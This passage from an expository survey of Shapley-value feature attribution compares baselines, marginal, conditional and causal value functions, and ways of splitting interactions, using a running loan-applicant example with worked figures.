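Xu and colleagues complain that a buyer who reads "−$97,000 for floor area" can't tell which floor area the house is being measured against. They borrow a method from estate agents, who price a house by comparing it with a similar one that sold recently, and use one such house as the baseline. Features with the same value in both houses get zero, and if the houses differ in only one feature, that feature gets the whole difference in price. Formally, this is Baseline Shapley with a carefully chosen baseline. It answers the complaint, but someone still has to pick the comparable house. Xu and colleagues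 propose choosing it at random, by a general measure of similarity, or by rules from the field in question.

### Which output to explain

The value function also depends on what the analyst takes the model's output to be. So far we have divided the applicant's score, but she may care instead about whether she gets the loan. If the bank lends to anyone with at least 25 points, only applicants with both a job and savings qualify. If we count approval as 1 and rejection as 0, and average over applicants at the first branch, then v(none) = 1/4, v(job) = v(savings) = 1/2 and v(both) = 1. The job and savings now get equal shares of 3/8. If the bank lowers the threshold to 5 points, everyone with a job qualifies and no one else does, so the job gets the whole difference of 1/2 between her outcome and the average, and savings get nothing.

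*Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (Kumar and Chandran, 2021) studies this for logit and probit models, two standard ways to turn a weighted sum of features into a probability. In the simplest case, the model adds a positive constant to the sum of two independent features, each with an average of zero and a weight of one. Analysts can explain the sum (the log-odds in a logit model), the probability, or the decision to accept or reject.

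If a person is exactly average on both features, both attributions are zero when we explain the sum but positive when we explain the probability. In the probit model with a constant of 1 and standard deviations of 2 and 1, the attributions for the probability are 0.135 and 0.048. They are positive because the curve from sum to probability flattens towards the top. Being well above average raises the probability by less than being equally far below average lowers it, so the average probability in the population is lower than the probability of the average person. Learning that someone is average therefore raises her expected probability, even though it does not change her expected sum.

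Kumar and Chandran also find regions where the same feature counts for the person on one scale and against her on another, or where the most important feature changes. Near the cut-off for acceptance, a tiny change in the record can flip the decision and abruptly shift its attributions. They conclude, correctly, that a model has no unique Shapley explanation. But choosing which output to explain is easier than choosing a baseline, because the bank knows which output it acted on. An explanation of a rejection should divide the decision among the features, or at least be labelled as dividing a different output.

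### Removing pixels and words

In a table of applicants, the analyst can at least replace a missing value with another applicant's, but a patch of an image or a word in a sentence has no such obvious replacement. Covert and colleagues list methods people have tried for images: turning the patch black or grey, extending the neighbouring pixels into it, blurring it, or having a generative model fill it with plausible content. Blurring fails their condition that the output not depend on what is absent, because large shapes, such as a mountain, remain recognizable.

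An all-black baseline has a different fault, which is that it can't give black pixels any credit, since replacing black with black changes nothing. In their 2021 work on propagating Shapley values, Chen and colleagues explained a classifier of small photographs and found that this baseline gave dark pixels very little credit, even where they were plainly part of the object. When they averaged over 1,000 random training images instead, the dark pixels received a large share of the credit.

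Masking patches of an image can also distort the prediction because the model was not trained on such images. Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026), in *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, show a brain scan that a classifier correctly labels "tumor". When they black out patches away from the tumour, the label changes to "healthy", although the tumour is still fully visible. An explanation built on such outputs would attribute much of the diagnosis to those irrelevant patches.

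They measured the effect in medical models for images, text and tables by comparing how often a model predicts each class with complete inputs and with features randomly removed. Even an ideal classifier should predict the most common diagnosis more often when given less evidence, so this comparison isn't a clean measure of bias. The scan with the visible tumour is better evidence that something has gone wrong.

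Other replacements, such as the average pixel value, helped inconsistently. Correcting the model's outputs worked better. Sridhar and colleagues trained a simple linear adjustment to make the outputs on incomplete inputs match the predictions on the complete inputs. This reduced the measured bias across the three kinds of data, often by more than retraining the model did. On the brain scans it also improved SHAP explanations, in the sense that the features they ranked highest were better able to sustain the prediction alone. But the adjustment changes the model's outputs on incomplete inputs, so it is another way of defining v. It may well be a better one, but the Shapley axioms give no reason to prefer it.

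Some models can leave out a feature without substituting another value. A vision transformer cuts an image into patches and processes them as a set, so it can skip a patch. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) gives examples in which transformers classify partly masked images correctly by discarding the masked patches, while ResNet-50, which needs the full grid of pixels, misclassifies them. However, built-in support for missing values does not always help. Sridhar and colleagues also tested XGBoost, a tree-based model for tabular data that accepts missing values, and found that leaving values blank increased the measured bias on two medical datasets.

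Words are no easier. Deleting a word shortens the sentence and moves the later words to new positions. Many analysts substitute something for it instead, but they don't agree on what:

- *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) puts a special mask token in place of the word. It avoids zeros and averages because they can feed the model artificial information.
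- *DeltaTrace* (2026), a method for explaining the answers of reasoning models, uses the internal representation of the marker that ends a text.
- Sridhar and colleagues typed the string "UNKWORDS" over missing words when they tested the language model Llama-3.1-8B on medical exam questions.
- *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) keeps the token's place in the prompt but treats its identity as unknown, so that it could have been anything in the model's vocabulary.

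These substitutes don't all affect a model's predictions in the same way. For instance, an end-of-text marker in the middle of a question may itself influence the prediction.

Replacing absent words with ordinary words drawn from the data avoids strange inputs but can give some words misleading ranks. Lu (2025) illustrates this in *Suboptimal Shapley Value Explanations* with the film review "plot is fun but confusing", which a version of the language model BERT, trained to judge sentiment, classed as negative. Lu computed Shapley values with random replacement words and with words chosen to fit the rest of the sentence, varying the number of samples. "Confusing" and "fun" mostly ranked as the most influential words, as they should, but the ranks of "plot" and "but" were often misleading.

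But replacement words carry their own sentiment. When the sampler filled the gaps to make "practice is fun but brief", the model gave a 0.51 probability that the review was negative. Restoring "plot", to make "plot is fun but brief", lowered that probability to 0.03. In this draw, "plot" seems to make the review much less negative, but only because the model happened to associate "practice" with negative reviews.

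Lu proposes giving more weight to replacements that give the model little information about the answer. This makes sense if the goal is to compare having a word with having no information. But a defender of random replacement could argue that the attribution correctly compares "plot" with the words that might have appeared in its place. Lu's standard for a misleading rank is also open to dispute, because Lu chose it from rankings suggested by language researchers, keeping the one that did best in a quantitative test.

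### Is it enough to state the choice?

The usual reply is that having many Shapley values does no harm, provided the analyst says which one she computed and it suits the purpose. A distance also depends on where one starts measuring, but people don't conclude that distances are arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) takes this position, arguing that every attribution method makes assumptions and that an attribution is meaningful only relative to those assumptions.

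They propose a checklist of ten things a study should report. Four correspond to the choices in this section: the model and output being explained, what counts as a feature, the baseline or reference population, and the value function. The other six are the sampling design, the axioms the method satisfies, the approximation error, the results of sanity checks, a measure of faithfulness or stability, and the known ways the method can fail in the study's setting.

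The first four can be reported briefly. For our applicant, the report might read: "We divide the score in points between job and savings. Absent features take the values of randomly chosen applicants at this branch, drawn without regard to the present features." Anyone with the model and the data could then reproduce 12.5 and 7.5, and see why another branch reports 10.5 and 13.5. *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis* (2026), which deals with patients who lack some kinds of medical data, similarly reports its attributions against two references, an input with every value at its average and a sample of real participants. When the model fills missing data with averages, the two references produce different attributions, which a reader could not tell from either one alone.

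The reply works well where different choices correspond to different questions someone might ask. A man of 74 can ask how he differs from the population or from other older men, and an applicant can ask about her score or about the decision. The reply works less well for black patches and "UNKWORDS". No doctor wants to know why the model predicts a tumour rather than whatever it would predict with a black square over part of the scan. The square is meant to represent missing information, and if it makes the model predict a healthy brain, disclosing its use in the methods section doesn't mean the result answers some other sensible question.

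Depending on which baseline it chooses, the bank could truthfully tell the applicant that her job contributed twice as much as her savings or that it contributed nothing, even if it fully disclosed the baseline. An expert with access to the model could try other baselines, but the applicant can't. The bank would help her more by computing the attributions under every convention that suits her question and telling her which conclusions hold under all of them.

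## Correlated features: conditional or marginal replacement

In the loan example, we have so far assumed that having a job and having savings are independent, in which case the marginal and conditional value functions agree. Suppose instead that half of the bank's applicants have both and the other half have neither. The model is still 10·x1 + 20·x1·x2. Real applicants now score either 30 or 0, and the average is 15. Our applicant scores 30, so the Shapley values divide 15 points between the two features.

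When only her job is present, the marginal value function assigns her savings half the time, for an expected score of 20. The conditional value function averages only over applicants with jobs, who all have savings, so its expected score is 30.

| Value function | v(none) | v(job) | v(savings) | v(both) | Job | Savings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 15 | 20 | 15 | 30 | 10 | 5 |
| Conditional | 15 | 30 | 30 | 30 | 7.5 | 7.5 |

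The marginal attributions favour the job because the formula gives 10 points for a job without savings and nothing for savings without a job. The conditional attributions are equal because the bank can infer from either fact that she has the other, and so that she scores 30. One can object that the marginal attributions use the score for a job without savings, a combination no applicant has, and that the conditional attributions are equal even though the formula treats the two features differently. Kumar and colleagues call the choice between the two methods a "catch-22".

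### Credit for an unused feature

Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019), in *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, argue against the conditional value function using a model that returns x1. In the data, x1 is 0 or 1 equally often, and a second feature, x2, always equals x1. For a record with x1 = 1, the output is 1 and the average output is 1/2. The marginal value function attributes the whole difference to x1. The conditional value function attributes 1/4 to each feature because x2 alone is enough to predict the output. It similarly gave credit to unused features in the diabetes study.

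The amount of credit that moves between features depends on how strongly they are correlated. Rozenfeld (2024), in *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values*, gives the formula for a weighted sum of two features, each with mean 0 and variance 1. With weights β1 and β2 and correlation ρ, the conditional attribution of the first feature is

$$\phi_1 = \beta_1x_1 + \frac{\rho}{2}\left(\beta_2x_1-\beta_1x_2\right).$$

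In the first feature's conditional attribution, the term β1x1 is the marginal attribution, and the rest comes from the correlation. If the weights are 2 and 3 and both features equal 1, the marginal attributions are 2 and 3, but at a correlation of 0.8 the conditional ones are 2.4 and 2.6. If β1 is zero, the first feature still gets a conditional attribution of ρβ2x1/2.

Janzing and colleagues argue that this is a mistake about causes. Seeing that an applicant has a job makes it more likely that she has savings. Typing "job" into the bank's form doesn't change what the form records about her savings. They therefore separate the applicant's real circumstances, which may influence one another, from the inputs that the program receives, which don't. To find the effect of some inputs, one sets them to the applicant's values and lets the others vary as they normally do. In the notation of the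 computer scientist Judea Pearl, where "do" marks a value that someone sets rather than observes,

$$E\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S)\right] = E\left[f(x_S,\,X_{\bar S})\right].$$

The right-hand side is the marginal value function, which is why many papers call this function "interventional". It ignores correlations between the present features and the absent ones, but keeps those among the absent features. The analyst doesn't need to know whether jobs lead to savings or the other way round, because the argument concerns only the program.

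On this view, Lundberg and Lee were wrong to define SHAP by the conditional value function in 2017, but the marginal function they used to approximate it gives the right values. Janzing and colleagues wanted to stop other researchers from trying to improve SHAP by estimating the conditional distributions better. The SHAP package's method for tree models had already moved toward conditional estimates, and they note that it has since changed.

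They also tested both value functions on linear models, using simulated data and smartphone measurements. They took each feature's correct attribution to be its weight times the difference between its value and its average, and the marginal attributions came much closer to this than the conditional ones. But for a linear model that product is the marginal attribution by definition, so any errors in the marginal attributions could come only from estimation. The experiment therefore adds little to the causal argument, which is persuasive as long as the question is what each input does inside the program.

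### Applicants who don't exist

To answer that question, the analyst has to run the program on made-up records. In the loan example, v(job) = 20 is the average of 30, the score with a job and savings, and 10, the score with a job alone. Nobody at the bank has a job alone. Write a for the score that the model would give such an applicant and b for the score it would give someone with savings alone. The marginal attributions are then

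$$7.5+\frac{a-b}{4}\ \text{ for the job and }\ 7.5-\frac{a-b}{4}\ \text{ for savings.}$$

The formula has a = 10 and b = 0, so the attributions are 10 for the job and 5 for savings. A model that gives 30 points for a job and ignores savings has a = 30 and b = 0, so the attributions are 15 and 0. A model that gives 30 points for savings and ignores the job has a = 0 and b = 30, so they are 0 and 15. All three models give every real applicant the same score, so no test on the bank's records could tell them apart. The conditional value function attributes 7.5 to each feature in all three models.

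If the bank's programmers wrote the formula by hand, they chose a and b, and an explanation can reasonably reflect that choice. If a model was trained on past applicants instead, its data included no one with only one of the two features, so its values for a and b are by-products of the training method.

The problem also arises when features are imperfectly correlated. Kumar and colleagues describe a model with three features, where an engineer made the third by multiplying the other two, so X3 = X1·X2 in every training record. To compute the value of the coalition of X1 and X2, the marginal value function draws X3 from other records, and the drawn value almost never equals the product. The model has learned little about such inputs, yet its outputs for them are used to explain an ordinary case. Rozenfeld gives the example of age and a driving licence, where the marginal value function may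 evaluate the model on a licensed driver who is too young to hold a licence.

Statisticians had raised the same objection to an older technique that measures a feature's importance by shuffling its values among records. Hooker, Mentch and Zhou (2019), in *Unrestricted Permutation forces Extrapolation*, criticised it for making the model extrapolate to combinations absent from its training data, so that the importance scores depend heavily on how the model extrapolates. Borgonovo, Cappelli and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy Feature Importance Avoids Unrestricted Permutations*, find such errors in all non-trivial measures of importance and propose three replacements that restrict or condition the shuffling. Frye, de Mijolla and colleagues (2020), in *Shapley explainability on the data manifold*, raised the objection against Shapley values. They recommend the conditional value function because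 it stays inside the "data manifold", the region where real records lie.

Taufiq, Blöbaum and Minorics (2023) point out in *Manifold Restricted Interventional Shapley Values* that a model could match the true function on every real record and still have marginal attributions quite different from that function's. Anyone who controls how a model behaves on off-distribution inputs can also make its explanations look benign.

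Rozenfeld regards all this as a practical problem of sparse data and poor extrapolation, but regards the faults of the conditional value function as matters of principle. That ranking seems hasty, because when job and savings always occur together, collecting more records won't produce an applicant with only one of them, and there is no correct value of a for the model to extrapolate to. Someone who maintains the program may still want to know a in case such an applicant appears, but our applicant has less reason to care about it.

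### Counting the same feature twice

The conditional value function doesn't need imaginary applicants, but its results depend on which columns the analyst lists as features. Kumar and colleagues show this by adding an exact copy of a feature.

In the first branch, job and savings are independent and their attributions are 12.5 and 7.5. Suppose the bank's database has a second column that records savings in another form and always agrees with the first. Either column gives the same information as both, so adding one or both to a coalition has the same effect as adding savings did before. The job adds 10 points if it joins before both columns, which happens in a third of the orders, and 15 otherwise, so its attribution is 10/3 + 2·15/3 ≈ 13.3. A savings column adds 5 points when it joins first (a third of the orders) and 10 when it joins second after the job (a sixth of them). In all other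 orders, the other savings column has already joined, so it adds nothing. Each column therefore gets 5/3 + 10/6 ≈ 3.3.

The two columns together get 6.7 points, less than the 7.5 that the single savings column got. With more copies, at least one savings column would nearly always join before the job, when savings add only 5 points. The savings columns' combined share would therefore fall towards 5 and the job's would rise towards 15. The applicant, the scores and the population statistics haven't changed.

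Kumar and colleagues are most concerned about audits. If one feature is a sensitive attribute and another seems harmless but always matches it, two auditors who include different features in their analysis will report different Shapley values for the same function.

The marginal value function does better here, though not perfectly. If the model ignores the new column, the job gets 12.5, the original savings column 7.5 and the new one 0. If the model averages the two columns, each gets 3.75, so savings still get 7.5 in total. But if the model multiplies them, as in 10·x1 + 20·x1·x2·x3, the job gets 11.7 and each savings column gets 4.2. All three versions agree on every real applicant. The last one gives different attributions because the marginal value function also depends on how the model scores inputs in which the two savings columns contradict each other.

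Copies of a feature also distort importance across a whole population. Verdinelli and Wasserman consider an outcome that depends on one feature when the dataset contains d identical copies of it. The feature's Shapley importance is 1/d of what it would be without the copies. Its LOCO is zero, since any copy can replace it without increasing the prediction error. A correction, which they call "a Faustian bargain", estimates how important the feature would be if it were independent of the others, but the estimate relies on regions with few records.

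### True to the model or true to the data

In *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020) reply to Kumar and colleagues that having two value functions isn't a flaw, because each suits a different purpose. They illustrate this with one experiment on loans and another on genes.

Chen and colleagues trained a logistic regression on LendingClub loan data to predict whether a borrower would default. They ranked each applicant's features by marginal attributions and again by conditional ones, then set the top ten in each ranking to their average values, one at a time and in order. The predicted log-odds of default fell much faster with the marginal ranking. Chen and colleagues conclude that marginal attributions are better for an applicant who wants to know what drove the bank's model.

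That result was nearly guaranteed. The log-odds in a logistic regression are a weighted sum of the features, so setting one feature to its average changes the log-odds by the feature's weight times the distance of its value from the average. This is the feature's marginal attribution, as shown above. The conditional ranking wastes some of the ten steps on features that have little weight but are correlated with features that have more. The experiment shows what the marginal value function measures, but an applicant who wants a different kind of answer need not take it as a reason to prefer marginal attributions.

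The gene experiment instead addressed a scientific question, which was how well attributions identify the genes that affect a drug response. Chen and colleagues used measurements of 1,000 genes in patients with acute myeloid leukaemia, a blood cancer. They picked 40 genes at random and simulated each patient's response to a drug as the sum of those 40 plus random noise. They then trained a lasso model to predict the response, ranked the genes by their average absolute attribution, and counted how many of the 40 appeared near the top. The rankings from both value functions were better than a random ranking, and the conditional one included more of the 40 genes at every cutoff.

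The likely reason is that lasso tends to keep one gene from a correlated group and drop the others. If it keeps the wrong one, the true gene gets no credit under the marginal value function but some under the conditional one, which also credits irrelevant genes in the group. The conditional function would therefore give a biologist a better list of candidates to test, but the biologist couldn't read it as a list of causes.

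Chen and colleagues found an easier way to get this benefit. They replaced lasso with elastic net, a similar regression that spreads its weights over correlated features, and computed marginal attributions for the new model. This worked about as well as conditional attributions for lasso. Fitting elastic net took seconds, compared with six hours for estimating the conditional attributions.

"True to the Model or True to the Data?" concludes that the marginal value function is "true to the model", the conditional one is "true to the data", and the analyst should choose between them by purpose. It recommends the marginal one for most explanations of models. The label "true to the data" overstates what the conditional value function achieves. That function averages a model's outputs, so if the model has learned the wrong relationship, the attributions will describe the data badly too.

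The conditional value function may be better used to detect proxies. A lender can leave race out of a model and still discriminate through postcodes, a practice known as redlining. The marginal value function gives race no credit, but the conditional one can give it some, because knowing an applicant's race changes her expected score. Chen and colleagues used a health survey of 25,535 people to train a linear model that predicts death within five years without using body mass index. When they added the index to the list of features to be explained, the conditional value function gave it some of the credit. They admit that an auditor could also find proxies by checking correlations directly.

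In *Null importance*, Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye (2026) help clarify the disagreement by asking what it means for a feature to be irrelevant. They find several answers, which differ when features are correlated. Suppose a model gives 30 points for having a job, and everyone in the population who has a job also has savings, and vice versa. Savings are irrelevant in that the function ignores them, but relevant in that knowing whether someone has savings tells us their score. If a feature is relevant only when it tells us something we couldn't learn from the other features, then both features are irrelevant, even though the model uses one of them. Raskutti and colleagues ask researchers to say which kind of irrelevance an importance score of zero is supposed to indicate, rather than look for a single correct definition.

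Conditional and marginal replacement give the same result when features are independent, so Chen and colleagues suggest rebuilding models on independent underlying factors. An analyst could then change one factor at a time without creating impossible records. However, she would have to find those factors, and an applicant would have to understand them.

### Adding causal knowledge

Another approach is to specify why the features are correlated. In *Asymmetric Shapley values*, Frye, Rowat and Feige (2019) drop the symmetry axiom and assign unequal weights to the orders in which features join. The other axioms still hold for any set of weights. An analyst who knows that jobs produce savings, for example, can count only the orders in which the job joins before savings.

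In the population where jobs and savings always go together, this gives the job all 15 points and savings none under the conditional value function. If savings led to jobs, savings would get all 15 points instead. The survey *Causal Machine Learning* (2022) explains that an analyst without a complete causal theory can put even one known cause first and let the remaining features join in random order.

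Rozenfeld notices that the average of (15, 0) and (0, 15) is (7.5, 7.5), which matches the conditional attributions. The same holds for any two features, since there are only two orders to average. He concludes that the conditional value function treats correlation as causation in both directions, and he calls it "fundamentally flawed". The algebra is correct, but the conclusion follows only if we read the attributions as causal effects. We can also use the same numbers to measure how much we learn about the applicant's score from each fact, without claiming that savings cause jobs or the reverse.

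Kumar and colleagues acknowledge that asymmetric values can deal with the copied savings column. If we treat the copy as an effect of the original, it gets nothing, and they say that the other attributions return to what they were. Whether they do depends on how the orders are weighted. Three orders put the original before the copy, and if they are equally likely, the job gets 13.3 and savings 6.7. To recover 12.5 and 7.5, the analyst must have the copy always join last or choose other weights with the same effect. The discrepancy supports their main objection, that the results are sensitive to how much the analyst claims to know.

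In *Causal Shapley Values*, Heskes, Sijben and colleagues (2020) keep all the orders and change the value function instead. Like Janzing and colleagues, they consider the effect of setting a feature, but they mean setting it in the world. If jobs produce savings, giving someone a job also gives her savings, and the value function includes the effect of both. Giving her savings from elsewhere doesn't change her job. The table shows our applicant's attributions for job and savings under different causal assumptions, when the two always occur together.

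| Why job and savings go together | Asymmetric values | Causal values |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs produce savings | 15 and 0 | 15 and 0 |
| Savings lead to jobs | 0 and 15 | 2.5 and 12.5 |
| Something else produces both | 7.5 and 7.5 | 10 and 5 |
| Each influences the other | 7.5 and 7.5 | 7.5 and 7.5 |

When savings lead to jobs, the job's causal value is still 2.5 points, because setting it first raises the expected score from 15 to 20. When something else causes both, setting one doesn't change the other, so the causal values equal the marginal attributions. Asymmetric values are the same in the last two rows because neither feature causally precedes the other in either row.

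The R and Python package *shapr* (2025) computes both kinds of value. Users must provide at least a partial causal order of the features. For causal values, they must also state whether an outside cause confounds each group of features that have no order among themselves.

The bank can't get this information from its records, which look the same in all four rows. In reality, a job helps people save, savings help people hold out for a good job, and age and education affect both. Critics can fairly say that the causal methods replace one debatable choice with another. Rozenfeld answers that an analyst who leaves out the causes still makes assumptions about them, and that it is better to state those assumptions. He has a point, because evidence can support or undermine a causal assumption. An economist could study whether jobs produce savings, but the bank can't choose between the marginal and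 conditional value functions by studying the labour market.

The causal methods also answer a different question from the one Janzing and colleagues had in mind. An applicant who wonders how her life led to a score of 30 may want to credit her job with the savings it made possible, but an engineer who wants to know which fields the program reads shouldn't credit the job with the effect of those savings.

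### Keeping to realistic records

Taufiq and colleagues look for a compromise that needs less causal knowledge. They start with the marginal value function, or more generally with the effect of setting the present features, and discard the made-up records that fall outside a region Z of realistic ones:

$$v(S)=E\left[f(X)\mid do(X_S=x_S),\ X\in Z\right].$$

The analyst has to choose Z and estimate it. Z can include every point where the data density exceeds some threshold, or it can be the smallest region that contains a given share of the data, such as 99.9%. In practice, analysts often estimate Z by training a second model to tell real records from artificial ones. When a coalition's features are held fixed and the rest are replaced, the resulting record must also have some chance of falling in Z, or there would be nothing to average.

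In their first test, Taufiq and colleagues used two features with a correlation of 0.85 and a true function that returns only the first. They then altered the function by adding five times the second feature outside a region containing 99.9% of the data. The altered function makes no errors on the test data. They computed attributions for 500 records and checked how often the second feature ranked as more important.

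| Value function | Original function | Altered function |
|---|---|---|
| Marginal | 0% | more than 50% |
| Restricted to realistic records | 4% | about 10% |

The marginal value function makes no errors on the original function, but changes to that function that affect almost no real records can overturn its ranking. The restricted version is much more stable but makes a few errors on the original function. The conditional value function ranked the unused feature first for more than 30% of records when applied to the original function.

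Taufiq and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between robustness and causal accuracy. A smaller Z keeps out more unrealistic records, but it moves the attributions further from the marginal ones and makes them depend more on the data. In the loan example, if Z contains only applicants who have both features or neither, then setting the job to 1 leaves only records with savings. As a result, v(job) = v(savings) = 30, and the attributions are 7.5 and 7.5, the same as the conditional ones. Savings would get 7.5 points even if the model ignored them. So the restriction works best when features are correlated but still vary separately, and it can't separate features that always vary together.

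Yeh and colleagues had earlier proposed, in 2022, multiplying the model's output by the density of the data, so that unlikely records count for less. Taufiq and colleagues show that this can explain the wrong function. Suppose two features, x1 and x2, follow independent standard normal distributions and the model is exp(x1²/2). Multiplying by the density cancels x1 and leaves a function of x2, so x1 receives zero attribution even though it is the only feature the model uses.

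### When equally good models disagree

So far the model has been fixed. In practice the bank trains it, and when features are correlated, training again with another random seed may produce a model with the same accuracy that relies on different features. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint, prove that this limits any ranking of features by their importance over a dataset. They would like a ranking to have three properties:

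- It is faithful if it puts one feature above another whenever the model's importance scores do.
- It is stable if it stays the same for every model that training might produce.
- It is complete if it puts one feature of every pair above the other, with no ties.

Suppose one good model relies more on the job and another relies more on savings. A complete and stable ranking must put the same feature first for both models, so it is unfaithful to one of them. This proof doesn't use the value function, and would apply to any importance score on which equally good models disagree. Caraker and colleagues say that the result isn't a criticism of SHAP, which correctly computes the Shapley values of each model.

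The loan example contains two such models, one that gives 30 points for a job and one that gives 30 points for savings. Both fit the bank's records perfectly when job and savings always go together. Marginal attributions rank the job above savings for the first model and below it for the second. The preprint uses the example of income and the ratio of debt to income, and warns that a random seed could change the official reason an applicant is given for refusal. In its survey of 77 public datasets, 68% had rankings that were unstable in this way.

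Changing the value function helps in one special case, when two features are exact copies. Conditional attributions depend only on how a model scores real applicants, so every model gives the copies equal attributions. The models then agree, but the tie leaves the ranking incomplete. When features are strongly correlated but not identical, good models can disagree about conditional attributions too. Caraker and colleagues prove that the impossibility extends to conditional attributions when the two features have equal effects and symmetrical positions in the causal structure.

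Their experiments don't settle how much the conditional value function helps when the effects differ. For features with a correlation of 0.9 and effects that differ by 0.2, retrained models disagree about the order 48% of the time in one table and never in another. They also used the SHAP package's "interventional" mode, which they concede isn't an exact implementation of conditional or causal values.

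They recommend training at least 25 models, averaging the importance scores, and reporting a tie when the models don't clearly favour one feature. The average describes what the training procedure tends to produce, so it may not describe the model that scored our applicant. Reporting the tied features together avoids some of this difficulty. When job and savings always go together, "your job and savings together account for all 15 points" is true of every model that fits the bank's records, under both the marginal and the conditional value function.

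## How interactions are divided among features

An ordinary Shapley explanation gives one number per feature, so it must split whatever two features are worth jointly. It can't include a statement like "Your job and savings together account for all 15 points." At the bank's first branch, where job and savings are independent, our applicant gets 12.5 for the job and 7.5 for savings. She can't tell from these numbers that the model awards 20 points only to people who have both.

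### Dividends

In 1963 the economist John Harsanyi gave a way to separate what players are worth jointly from what they are worth alone. He split the values of a game into dividends, where the dividend m(S) of a coalition S is the part of v(S) that its smaller subsets don't account for. The empty coalition's dividend is v(none), which is 10 for our applicant. Her job alone raises the value from 10 to 20, so its dividend is 10. Savings alone raise it from 10 to 15, so theirs is 5. These three numbers add up to 25, but v(both) is 30, which leaves a dividend of 5 for the pair. In symbols,

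$$m(S)=v(S)-\sum_{T\subsetneq S}m(T)=\sum_{T\subseteq S}(-1)^{|S|-|T|}\,v(T).$$

The Shapley value gives each member of a coalition an equal share of its dividend:

$$\phi_i=\sum_{S\ni i}\frac{m(S)}{|S|}.$$

In any one order of joining, the dividend of S is added when the last member of S joins, and that member gets all of it. Across all orders, each member of S joins last equally often, so each gets 1/|S| of the dividend on average. The job therefore gets 10 + 5/2 = 12.5 and savings get 5 + 5/2 = 7.5.

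It may seem odd that the pair's dividend is only 5 when the formula gives 20 points for the combination. But half of all applicants have savings, so v(job) already includes half of the 20 points. In the same way v(savings) includes half of them, and v(none) includes a quarter. The dividend is what remains: 20 − 10 − 10 + 5 = 5. With other reference cases it comes out differently:

| Absent features come from | Dividend of job | Dividend of savings | Dividend of the pair | Attributions |
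|---|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants at the first branch | 10 | 5 | 5 | 12.5 and 7.5 |
| Applicants at the second branch | 6 | 9 | 9 | 10.5 and 13.5 |
| Someone with neither | 10 | 0 | 20 | 20 and 10 |
| Someone with a job only | 0 | 20 | 0 | 0 and 20 |

How much two features interact in a prediction therefore depends on more than the model. Under the conditional value function, the interaction can even come from the data. When job and savings always go together, v(none) is 15 and the other three values are 30, so the dividends are 15 for job, 15 for savings and −15 for the pair. The negative dividend corrects for double counting, because either fact reveals the other. It is −15 even for the model that gives 30 points for a job and ignores savings.

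Dividends can also be split unequally. In *Beyond Shapley Values*, Il Idrissi, Fernandes Machado and Charpentier (2025) describe a family of rules that use other weights. The attributions still sum to the total as long as the weights for each coalition sum to one. One such rule, which *Unveil Sources of Uncertainty* (2025) describes, splits each dividend in proportion to what the members are worth individually. The job would then get two thirds of the pair's 5 points, for attributions of 13.3 and 6.7.

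The argument for equal shares is that removing either member of a pair removes the pair's whole dividend, so there is no reason to credit one more than the other. Symmetry then requires equal shares, and additivity lets us divide each dividend separately, regardless of what the members contribute elsewhere. The proportional rule loses this separation because its shares depend on the members' individual values, and it is undefined when those values are both zero.

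Il Idrissi and colleagues think the choice of weights matters less than the choice of value function. This is true at the first branch, where dividing the 5 points differently can only move the job's attribution between 10 and 15, while different baselines moved it between 0 and 20. But when the comparison is with someone who has neither feature, there are 20 joint points to divide, and the job's attribution could be anywhere from 10 to 30.

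### Different models with the same attributions

Kumar and colleagues use an extreme case to show how much equal shares can hide. The model multiplies d independent features, each with an average of zero. If a coalition leaves out any feature, the average output is zero, so the only nonzero dividend belongs to the full set of d features. Each feature therefore gets f(x)/d, whatever its own value. With two features whose values are 10 and 0.1, the output is 1 and each feature gets 0.5.

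This makes some sense, because replacing either value with its average of zero would make the product zero. But the attributions don't measure the effect of a small change. Adding 0.1 to the second feature doubles the output to 2, while adding 0.1 to the first raises it only to 1.01.

Sivill and Flach (2023), in *Shapley Sets*, discuss a model that mixes the two kinds of effect:

$$f=x_1+2\,x_2x_3.$$

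The features are again independent with averages of zero, and the record is (1, 1, 1). The only nonzero dividends are 1 for x1 and 2 for the pair of x2 and x3, so each feature gets an attribution of 1. The model x1 + x2 + x3 has the same output of 3 and the same attributions. But a small change in x2 moves the first model's output twice as much as an equal change in x1, while in the second model the two changes have equal effects.

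Removing one feature at a time would give x2 and x3 two points each but, as in the loan example, the total would be too high (5 instead of 3). Sivill and Flach accept that equal attributions make sense as shares of the difference from the average, but they object that readers will take the numbers as a guide to how the model behaves.

Their remedy is to split the features into groups that don't interact with one another and credit each group as a whole, which here gives 1 to x1 and 2 to the pair. This works well when the groups are small, but each feature can belong to only one group. If age interacts with income and income with rent, all three must be in one group even if age and rent don't interact. For the loan applicant, the method would credit job and savings jointly with 20 points, which is true but doesn't separate the 10 points for the job alone from the rest. Interaction indices,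 the subject of the next section, avoid this by giving numbers to overlapping groups.

### Interactions that cancel

Equal shares can also bring an attribution down to zero for a feature that matters a great deal. Kumar, Scheidegger and colleagues (2021), in *Shapley Residuals*, give the example of a university that admits applicants on the basis of gender and department alone. With their scores multiplied by five for readability, the model is:

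| Applicant | Score |
|---|---|
| Woman, department A | 0 |
| Man, department A | 10 |
| Woman, department B | 10 |
| Man, department B | −20 |

The university admits anyone with a score above zero. The two genders are equally common, as are the two departments, and gender is independent of department, so the average score is 0.

A woman applies to department A and is rejected. If we knew only her gender or only her department, we would expect a score of 5, the average of 0 and 10. Her actual score is 0, so the dividends are 5 for gender, 5 for the department and −10 for the pair. Splitting the pair's −10 equally gives each feature 5 − 10/2 = 0. The explanation therefore attributes nothing to her gender, although a man who applied to the same department would have scored 10 and been admitted.

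Dividing interactions equally only partly explains this result. Her score equals the average, so the total to be divided is zero, and the two features play identical roles in the game. Any symmetric rule whose attributions sum to the total must therefore give both features zero.

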